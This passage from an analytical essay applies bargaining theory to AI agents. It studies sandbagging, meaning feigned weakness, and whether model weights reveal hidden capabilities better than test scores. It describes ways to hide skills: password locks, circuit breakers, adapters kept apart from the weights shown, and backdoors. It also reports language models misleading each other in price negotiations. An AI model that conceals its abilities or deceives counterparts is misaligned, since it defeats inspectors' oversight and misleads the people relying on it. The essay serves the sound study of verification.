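| B is weak | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B is strong | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Arming lowers a weak B's chances by 0.1 and a strong B's by 0.2, and it takes 0.15 off A's own payoff, so A gains from arming only against a strong B. If A is unsure which it faces, and q is the probability that B is strong, A arms when 0.1 × (1 − q) + 0.2 × q is more than 0.15, which means when q is above 0.5.

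Suppose that A starts out believing that B is strong with probability 0.6. In the equilibrium that Slantchev favours, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, his formulas give these results:

- A weak B always demands 0.65 of the prize.
- A strong B demands 0.85 a third of the time and 0.65 the rest of the time.
- A accepts every demand of 0.65. It refuses a demand of 0.85 about 57% of the time, then arms and fights.

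A strong B does equally well with either demand, because 0.43 × 0.85 + 0.57 × 0.5 is about 0.65. A weak B would average only about 0.42 from the high demand, so it never makes that demand. The high demand therefore proves that B is strong, while the low demand only lowers A's estimate that B is strong from 60% to 50%.

In this case the low demand never leads to a fight, and a strong B makes it because it is safe and fairly generous. With other numbers, a strong B would rather fight even an armed opponent than live with the low demand, and it makes that demand hoping A will refuse and fight unprepared.

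A larger advantage from surprise can make deception rarer. If surprise raised a strong B's chance to 0.9 instead of 0.8, A would arm once it thought B was more than 25% likely to be strong, and a strong B would feign weakness only 22% of the time. Slantchev explains that a side with more to lose from surprise takes more precautions, which leaves fewer opportunities to fool it.

In another equilibrium of the model, B's demand always reveals its strength. With the numbers above, a weak B would then get only 0.4, and a strong B would be refused at least 60% of the time. Slantchev uses this to question the common view that democracies bargain better because open debate makes their threats believable. A government that cannot hide its resolve may get worse terms when it is unwilling to fight and run greater risks when it is willing. How far this applies to real governments is uncertain, since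 he selects one of several equilibria and does not test the model on data. The basic mechanism does not depend on which equilibrium he selects. *The Scope of Demands*, a book chapter on diplomatic threats, notes that the political scientist Trager also showed why states might feign weakness to catch an adversary unprepared.

Slantchev's own word for this behaviour is "sandbagging", the same term that AI researchers use for models.

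### What makes a sign believable

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that anyone can make freely and nobody can check. Cheap talk can be useful when two sides want the same thing, as when they are choosing a place to meet. A rival learns little about strength from it, because a weak side would make the same statement.

A costly signal is an action that a weaker side would not find worth copying. In the economist Michael Spence's well-known example, a degree can show an employer that someone is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able people find studying easier. The signal depends on how much harder studying is for less able people, not on how hard it is overall.

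The worked example shows how large that difference may have to be. Suppose that the sides split the gains from peace evenly, so that a B thought to be weak receives 0.3 and a B thought to be strong receives 0.6. Looking strong is worth 0.3 to a weak B. It is worth only 0.1 to a strong B, which could otherwise refuse the low offer and fight for 0.5. A signal separates the two only if

cost to a strong B < 0.1 and cost to a weak B > 0.3

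so the signal must be more than three times as expensive for a weak B. Spending the same sum of money on a parade would not work for either. If surprise is worth more than 0.1, a strong B does not want to send any signal, however cheap.

The signals Fearon lists for states are building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, stationing troops abroad, and making public promises that would be embarrassing to break. He points out that the most convincing signals often carry a real risk of war, because a state less willing to fight is more afraid of taking that risk. A signal meant to prevent a war caused by miscalculation can therefore make war more likely. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, adds that mobilisation raises a side's chance of winning. Mobilisation therefore changes the strength it is supposed to signal, unlike a degree that teaches nothing.

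Some signals are honest even though they take little effort to produce, because a weaker rival physically cannot produce them. Biologists call such a signal an index. Claw marks high on a tree, for example, show that the animal could reach that far. Similarly, an agent that solves a hard problem unaided shows that it can solve such problems, since it could not do so without the skill, however strong its incentive to exaggerate.

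An animal that can scratch high can also scratch low, so the height of its scratches shows a minimum for its reach but no maximum. For the same reason, a good test score is stronger evidence about a model's ability than a poor one. A signal that is honest in both directions must be something a strong rival cannot weaken at will, and a model's weights may be such a signal.

### When silence counts as bad news

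A side can also let its rival check its claims, for example by admitting inspectors. Game theorists call this verifiable disclosure. Unlike cheap talk, it lets a side withhold the truth but not present something false as verified.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued separately in 1981 that the ability to disclose private information can be enough to make people reveal all of it. Imagine four sellers whose goods are worth $20, $30, $40 and $50. Each can prove the value for free, and buyers pay what they expect a good to be worth. If all four stay silent, buyers pay the average, $35, so the sellers with the $40 and $50 goods gain by proving their value. Buyers then expect a silent seller's good to be worth $25, so the seller with the $30 good proves its value too. Only the $20 good is left, and buyers can infer its value from the seller's silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

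Applied to strength, the argument implies that a rival who refuses inspection is weak. This holds only under certain conditions, and DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, review the cases in which it fails:

- Disclosure may be expensive, so that the gain from proving a small advantage does not cover the cost.
- The other side may not know whether a silent party has any proof to offer. Suppose each of the four sellers has only an even chance of holding a certificate. Buyers will then pay a silent seller about $32, because some good sellers simply have no proof. The seller of the $30 good now keeps quiet even with a certificate.
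- Disclosure can fail without either problem, for instance if an inspection would reveal something else that the other side could use.

The argument also assumes that every rival wants to look strong. If surprise is valuable, the strongest rivals may stay silent as well as the weakest, so silence no longer has one obvious meaning.

DiGiovanni and Clifton, researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, illustrate the third failure with two countries that dispute a territory. Country 2's army may be strong or weak, and the country has a vulnerable site in one of two places. Country 1 would gain from attacking the right place but would lose more from attacking the wrong one, so it will not attack on a guess. Inspectors who assess Country 2's army would also find the vulnerable site. A strong Country 2 therefore refuses an inspection that would have led to a better offer. If Country 1 thinks Country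 2 is unlikely enough to be strong, it makes a low offer and the two go to war.

In the worked example with an even split, a strong B gains 0.1 by revealing its strength. If it would lose more than that from the attack on its weak point, it is better off refusing the inspectors.

### Programs that disclose on conditions

Country 2 would accept the inspection if it were sure Country 1 would not misuse the result. Promises between states are hard to enforce, but computer programs might be able to read each other's code before they act. DiGiovanni and Clifton study what becomes possible if each side can commit to a rule such as "I will reveal my private information to you only if your rule is to reveal yours and then keep to the agreed settlement". A party with any other rule learns nothing and faces punishment.

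They prove that such rules can support any outcome that is achievable and gives each side at least what it could secure if the others were punishing it. This includes every outcome that wastes nothing. In the two-country example, the strong Country 2 can disclose everything because Country 1 has already committed not to attack the weak point. Being able to disclose without conditions does not guarantee this.

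The simplest rules cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, which would be of little use between systems from different developers. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct a program that judges others by what they do. It runs the other program to see whether that program discloses and cooperates, and then responds in kind. Two programs that each run the other could go on for ever, so with a small probability ε the program cooperates without checking. A cheat can exploit this, but its expected gain is at most

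δ = u × ((1 − ε)⁻² − 1)

where u is the largest payoff available in the game. With ε = 0.01, the limit is about 2% of u, and with ε = 0.05 it is about 11%.

The theorem describes an ideal, and DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither present-day AI systems nor human institutions are transparent enough to meet it. An agent would have to prove that the code it shared controls its behaviour, and sharing the code might reveal its private information before any conditions apply. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code and the private information in separate modules, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other in a sealed environment that deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on something it should not. Neither seems easy for neural networks, whose commitments may be spread across millions of weights in a form that a rival's system can't interpret.

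Honest disclosure would also leave some disagreements unresolved. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges notes that two sides can begin with different assumptions about how likely various secrets are, and that no rule of rationality determines which assumptions are correct. In the worked example, q is such an assumption. A strong B that expects A to use q = 0.7 will wait for an offer of 0.5, but if A uses q = 0.5, B will receive 0.2. Torges adds that in a machine-learning system, such assumptions may depend on accidents of training. The two sides may also disagree about what split is fair and be committed to refusing offers below what they consider fair. He thinks both problems are more likely between independently trained systems, and that greater intelligence would not remove them.

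### Language models with something to hide

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested how current language models bargain with private information. Two copies of a model haggled over groceries, one as buyer and one as seller. Each had a limit price, and the buyer's was always higher, so a deal could always benefit both. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and named a price. Once the buyer's bid reached the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint between the two prices.

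The researchers varied who knew the other side's limit and ran 320 negotiations for each of five models. In theory, the informed side should take most of the gain, which is the difference between the two limits. The table shows how much the informed side got when only it knew both limits. GPT-5.2, which was also one of the bargainers, rated the informed side's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest), with 1 for misleading but technically true statements and 2 for withholding information.

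| Model | Informed seller's share of the gain | Informed buyer's share of the gain | Honesty of informed seller | Honesty of informed buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 32% | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 35% | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 37% | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 33% | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 35% | 1.25 | 1.23 |

The informed side got less than half in every case. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the uninformed side opened with extreme prices and the informed side gave way. The informed models did try to mislead. In one negotiation, a seller that could accept $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price. Outright lies were rare, although a Claude Opus 4.7 seller once claimed a minimum about a dollar above its real one. The uninformed models were mildly trusting, so scepticism does not explain the informed side's poor results.

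These models misreported their positions without being told to, but they were bad at profiting from it. Training could easily make them better at it. When the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward only for its own profit, it bargained better but less honestly. A trained buyer moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the available gain, and its honesty score dropped by 0.35. Trained sellers' scores dropped by as much as 0.72, and one seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the buyer traded at a loss.

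The experiment is about limit prices, not strength. Sides that failed to agree lost only the missed deal, and neither could prove a claim, so all the messages were cheap talk. The experiment therefore tests the temptation to misreport, and gives much less evidence about how often misreporting between AI agents would lead to a damaging conflict. The untrained models reached agreement at least 97.5% of the time in every condition. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals, and in some conditions the total gain fell by up to 14% of what was available. Its messages were nearly the same bland pleasantries as before, but it named different prices.

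## Whether weights reveal an agent's strength better than its performance

The haggling models misled each other about price limits that neither side could check. An AI agent's ability is different, because much of it lies in weights that a rival could in principle examine and retrain. The argument for trusting weights over test results has four steps:

1. Training that hides an ability usually leaves it in the weights.
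2. A rival who holds the weights can bring the ability back.
3. Hiding strength in the weights is harder than hiding it in performance.
4. The weights are therefore the more honest signal of strength.

The conclusion only compares weights with performance as signals of an agent's strength, so a few exceptions would not refute it. Exceptions still matter a great deal in a conflict, because the rival most worth inspecting is the one that has tried hardest to hide something.

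### Whether the ability stays, and who can bring it back

The evidence for step 1 is strong where the owner used a method that takes little compute. In experiments by Deeb and Roger, Łucki and colleagues, and Che and colleagues, brief retraining brought back much of the suppressed knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing refusals hardly changed what a model knew. Even the model that Lee, Foote and colleagues trained to copy an oracle relearned the unwanted skill much faster than the oracle did.

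The exceptions are O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which resisted fine-tuning because their developers had planned for it before pretraining, and UNDO, which needed well over half the compute of training an oracle to match the oracle's resistance. So step 1 holds unless the owner does something close to a new training run.

Step 2 is weaker because a rival with the weights must also suspect the right skill and have good examples of it. In the blind audit by Taylor and colleagues, the auditors missed Oak because they never trained it on the right task. Their demonstrations also came from Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model than the ones they were inspecting. A rival bargaining with an agent stronger than its own has no stronger model to supply demonstrations, and Greenblatt and colleagues found that demonstrations from a weaker model often recovered only part of a hidden skill.

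A weaker rival can overcome this by rewarding the model's own successes, as Greenblatt and colleagues did for programming, unless the skill is hidden so well that the model almost never succeeds. A determined owner can also protect the skill against retraining. Le and colleagues recovered at most 19% of the skill from their circuit-broken models, and Niyigaba and colleagues found that fine-tuning failed to recover it even from some models with a plain password lock.

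Weights have the clearest advantage over performance as evidence of an agent's strength when its owner has made no preparations. An agent can lower its test score by not trying, and the auditors who could not retrain the models misjudged four out of five. To lower what a rival can recover from the weights, the owner needs a protective method that works or has to actually remove the capability. However, almost nobody in these experiments was trying to defeat an inspector who could retrain the model. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained against detectors that read their activations learned to fool them. Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoors rule out any general guarantee that an inspector will find what is hidden. If rivals began to inspect each other's weights routinely, owners would prepare for the inspection, and weights would lose some of their advantage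 over performance.

### What an inspection is worth in a bargain

The earlier bargaining example shows how good an inspection has to be. If A thinks the probability that B is strong is above 0.6, it offers 0.5, which B always accepts. Otherwise, A offers 0.2, which only a weak B accepts. When A's initial estimate of that probability, q, is 0.3, A offers 0.2 and the chance of conflict is 0.30.

Now let A inspect B's weights before making its offer. If B is strong, the inspection finds the hidden strength with probability r. If B is weak, the inspection reports strength anyway with probability f, the false alarm rate. With r = 0.9 and no false alarms, there are three cases:

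- B is strong and the inspection finds it, with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A offers 0.5 and B accepts.
- B is strong and the inspection misses it, with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. A offers 0.2 and B fights.
- B is weak, with probability 0.70. A offers 0.2 and B accepts.

The chance of conflict falls from 0.30 to 0.03. A is also right to make the low offer when the inspection finds nothing, because the probability that B is strong then drops to 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.70), about 4%.

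False alarms weaken a positive finding. After one, A's estimate that B is strong is

P(strong | finding) = rq ÷ (rq + f(1 − q))

and A makes the high offer only if this is above 0.6. Rearranging gives

f < (2 ÷ 3) × rq ÷ (1 − q) = (2 ÷ 3) × 0.27 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.26

| False alarm rate f | A's estimate after a finding | A's offer after a finding | Chance of conflict | Average value to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
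| 0 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.704 |
| 0.10 | 79% | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.683 |
| 0.25 | 61% | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.652 |
| 0.30 | 56% | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.650 |

The chance of conflict stays at 0.03 until f passes about 0.26, then jumps back to 0.30 because a finding no longer persuades A to change its offer. This limit on f also depends on how common hidden strength is. With r still at 0.9, the limit is 0.60 if half of all rivals are strong, but below 0.07 if only one in ten is, so an inspector looking for something rare needs a very low false alarm rate.

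An imperfect inspection can cause a conflict. Suppose q = 0.7, so that A would offer 0.5 without inspecting and there would be no fighting. With r = 0.9 and no false alarms, an inspection that finds nothing lowers A's estimate that B is strong to 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.30), about 19%. A then offers 0.2, and every strong B that the inspection missed fights, which happens 7% of the time. A still prefers to inspect because it gains more from low offers to weak rivals than it loses in the extra fights. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay on artificial general intelligence, Clifton similarly warns that although a perfect ability to disclose and make commitments might eliminate some causes of conflict, a partial improvement could make conflict worse.

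Getting B's consent is another difficulty, because in this example a strong B ends up with 0.5 whether or not A finds its strength, and A keeps everything the inspection saves. If surprise would help a strong B in a fight, which Slantchev gives as the reason for feigning weakness, B loses by agreeing. A could persuade B to agree by promising it a larger share beforehand, but only if B could trust the promise.

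Nobody knows r or f for real models, so the 0.9 above is an assumption. In the audit by Taylor and colleagues, once the team could retrain the models, it caught one of two sandbagging models but still suspected two of three harmless ones. If these proportions were the true rates, a finding would make A slightly less confident that B is strong. The samples are far too small to establish the rates, but they give no reason to assume f is below 0.26.

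Both rates also depend partly on B. A strong B can protect its skill before the inspection, which lowers r. A weak B gains from a false alarm, because A then offers it 0.5 instead of 0.2, so it has a reason to make its model appear to be hiding something. It could teach the model the answers to a known test and lock them behind a password. An inspector who broke the lock would then see a large recovery in performance. Keeping the test questions secret would prevent this.

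### Strength that is not in the weights

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026 by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC-AGI-3 is made up of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and a harness is the software that connects a model to its task. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations. The table gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

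| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings, but the gap at the "max" setting is almost as large. The same model, with the same weights, scored from 17.5% to 99.9% depending on its effort setting and harness. A rival that examined only the weights and ran them in a plain harness would badly underestimate the system its opponent uses.

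A good reply to this objection is that a harness distorts demonstrated performance even more. Someone watching an agent perform sees it only in the harness its owner picked, while someone with the weights can try several, including better ones than the owner's. Some of what looks like tooling may also come from the weights. In a third setup, where GPT-6 Astra could run its own code, ARC Prize saw it write a maze solver for one game and then add programs for combat and for predicting moving patrols. The ability to build these tools was already in the model.

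Owners can misjudge their own models for the same reason. OpenAI was puzzled by the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, which tripled once the company retained the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The bargaining example assumes that B knows its own strength. If B doesn't, it might enter a fight that it wrongly expects to win or lose, and an inspection could inform both sides.

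Other parts of an agent's strength depend less on its weights. One is the number of chips its owner can run it on. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that more computation at run time can add capabilities without new training. Another is willingness to fight. Clifton counts it as private information, along with ability, because a rival needs to know how much the other side thinks it would lose in a conflict. A relearning test measures ability, and because it retrains the model, it may also change the model's inclinations.

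### Skills kept in another file

An owner can also move the skill out of the weights it shows and into an adapter, a small file of extra weights that change a model's behaviour when loaded. An inspector who gets only the base model can retrain it as much as they like without finding the skill. An owner who wanted to deceive a rival could show this stripped model and use the full one in a fight. REX, a method that Jin and colleagues designed to make models safer, shows how cleanly a skill might be separated from the rest of a model, since the developer can delete and restore the sub-networks that hold it.

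The skill could also sit in a second model that the agent calls on for help, or in a library of documents. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, for example, answered biology questions well once they had the relevant text in the prompt. The best response is to inspect the whole system, including adapters and supporting models, though this only partly solves the problem. It is much easier for an inspector to confirm that a listed component is what the owner claims than to confirm that the list is complete.

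Of the ways to hide a skill from inspectors, only actually removing it leaves weights that accurately reflect what the model can do. For an ordinary weapon, giving up the capability to pass an inspection would amount to disarmament. But weights are easy to copy, so unless every other copy is destroyed, an owner can remove the skill from the inspected copy and still have it in another. Inspectors would correctly find the first copy weak, but the owner would be as strong as before.

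*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers limiting copies of a model by keeping its weights in a few physical locations, such as the data centre that trained it. The security would have to be very strong, including against insiders who might smuggle a copy out, and the other side would have to be able to verify it. Protection against the most capable states could take many years to build.

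### Whether the weights shown are the weights in use

Suppose A has inspected a set of weights and wants to know whether B's deployed agent runs on them. A can partly check this with a hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can calculate from a file and that changes completely if a single number in the file changes. A can record the hash of the inspected weights and compare it with the hash of whatever B runs later. B could report the old hash, so something B does not control has to calculate the new one.

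Secure hardware can show that the weights in use are the ones that were inspected. A trusted execution environment is an area of a chip that isolates a computation from the machine's owner and signs a statement of what ran inside it. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a scheme in which the hardware hashes the weights at startup and signs the result. The hash covers both the base model and its adapter, so it would expose an owner who loaded a different adapter after the inspection. Any outsider, such as a regulator, can check the signature. *KNOX* (2026) applies the idea to systems made of several models. It attaches a proof of the weights, input and output to each answer, so the owner cannot secretly swap one of the models.

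Such proofs are still hard to obtain. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer them through their programming interfaces, although Nvidia's chips support the underlying technology. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) is more hopeful, citing a Microsoft service that publishes which model versions it has approved and a technical approach that Anthropic has published. The two accounts are compatible because customers cannot yet use a design that has only been published. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the technology needs more research before treaties can rely on it.

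A verifier who has its own copy of the weights can avoid secure hardware by repeating some of the computation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a verifier who knows the exact weights, the type of chip and details of the software can reproduce a model's outputs down to the last bit. Tens to hundreds of ordinary processors are enough to check a sample, however much the owner computes. If a share m of the answers comes from an undeclared model and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

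1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If an undeclared model produces 1% of the answers, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. If the owner saves that model for one answer in a million, the same 300 checks give a 0.03% chance. The method is designed to catch an owner who misreports a percentage of a large operation. Random sampling would almost certainly miss a rival who holds a hidden skill in reserve for one decisive moment.

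Cryptographic proofs would let someone check a model without a copy of its weights, but full proofs take hundreds of seconds per question for models with billions of weights. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts this to milliseconds. The model's owner commits to a record of the whole computation, then reveals a few randomly chosen parts of it. The security argument assumes that models that do different things leave clearly different records. A password-locked model and its unlocked version may be a harder case, because they could share nearly all their weights.

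These methods all prove that a particular model produced a particular answer, but not that the owner has no other model running elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes the same point about monitoring the use of AI systems, which works only if it covers every instance.

### The cost of showing them

An inspector can count tanks without being able to use them, but an inspector who receives a model's weights can run the model, copy it and study its weaknesses. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) analyses the same problem for inventors, who must describe an invention to sell it, which lets the buyer use it without paying.

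In the bargaining example with an even split, a strong B gains only 0.1 by revealing its strength. Suppose a copy of B's model would cut B's chance of winning by d, and surprise would have raised that chance by s. B then agrees to hand over its weights only if d + s is below 0.1. For an agent whose strength consists mostly of its model, d alone could easily be larger than 0.1.

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control between states to be that monitoring must make a state's arms visible enough to reassure its rival, but not so visible that the state becomes less secure. China's secrecy in the Korean War fits this pattern. Slantchev notes that the American-led side had far superior air power, so Chinese troops who revealed themselves might have been destroyed before they could fight.

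Daley, who writes about monitoring large AI training runs, draws on the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspections could have settled doubtful cases, but they would also have created opportunities for spying. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. Daley expects AI to make this dilemma worse, because better analysis lets an inspector infer more from the same data. The inspected side then restricts access, doubts grow, and the other side demands more access.

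The most promising proposals aim to let a rival learn the result of an inspection without getting the weights. Clifton suggests that copies of the agents could inspect each other and send back only what the bargain requires. *NDAI Agreements* places both sides' agents in secure hardware that releases only the agreed output. To test for latent capability this way, B would supply its weights, and A would supply its own examples and test questions. The sealed environment would fine-tune a temporary copy of B, test it, give A a score for B's strength, and delete the copy.

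This inspection combines existing ideas and has gaps. The schemes above certify a model's answers, but it would also have to certify the model's retraining. The score could reveal something B wants to hide. A series of narrow tests could map which skills B has and which it lacks, so adding tests to make the inspection more reliable would also help A learn where to attack. Daley recommends limiting what an inspector can keep and measuring how much leaks through repeated questions, but says some leakage is unavoidable. A trusted third party could run the tests in place of the secure hardware, but it would hold both sides' most valuable files and be an obvious target for thieves.

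DiGiovanni and Clifton's conditional rules would make the leaked information less dangerous, but B still has to trust that its rival's commitment is real. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists interpretability tools as one way future AIs might prove their commitments. Weights would then be evidence of an agent's intentions as well as its strength, although even finding a skill in them is hard with present methods.

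### Feigned weakness and claimed strength

Access to a model's weights is more useful for exposing feigned weakness than for proving a claim of strength. If retraining the model on a small amount of data brings out an ability that the data could not have taught, the model was stronger than it appeared. A poor score can't show this, because a weak model and one pretending to be weak can get the same score.

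A strong agent that wants recognition can more easily get it by solving a hard problem in front of its rival. The rival may doubt that the agent worked unaided, since a person or a larger model could have helped. A fingerprint of the weights and a signed record of the computation answer much of that doubt without requiring the agent to hand over its weights. A retraining test would add little, and it would make the agent's claim less clear, because some of the resulting score might come from ability that the retraining added.

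A retraining test is most useful against a strong rival that is pretending to be weak, but that rival also has the most to lose by allowing it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that, as AI agents grow more capable, such strategic reasons for secrecy will become the more important limit on what they tell each other. Such tests therefore seem more likely when the weights are already public, or when both sides agreed to them before either knew who would be stronger, than in the middle of a dispute.

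Proving weakness is harder still. A weak B might want to prove it if A were arming against a threat that did not exist. Every failed attempt to recover a skill lowers A's estimate. In the example, an inspection with r = 0.9 lowered it from 30% to 4%, but if the hiding method were good enough to push r down to 0.1, the same failure would lower it only to 28%. Taylor and colleagues faced this problem when they wrote the rules of their game. They had no reliable way to verify that a model had really lost an ability, so they allowed no harmless model to score more than five points below the model it was made from on any test.
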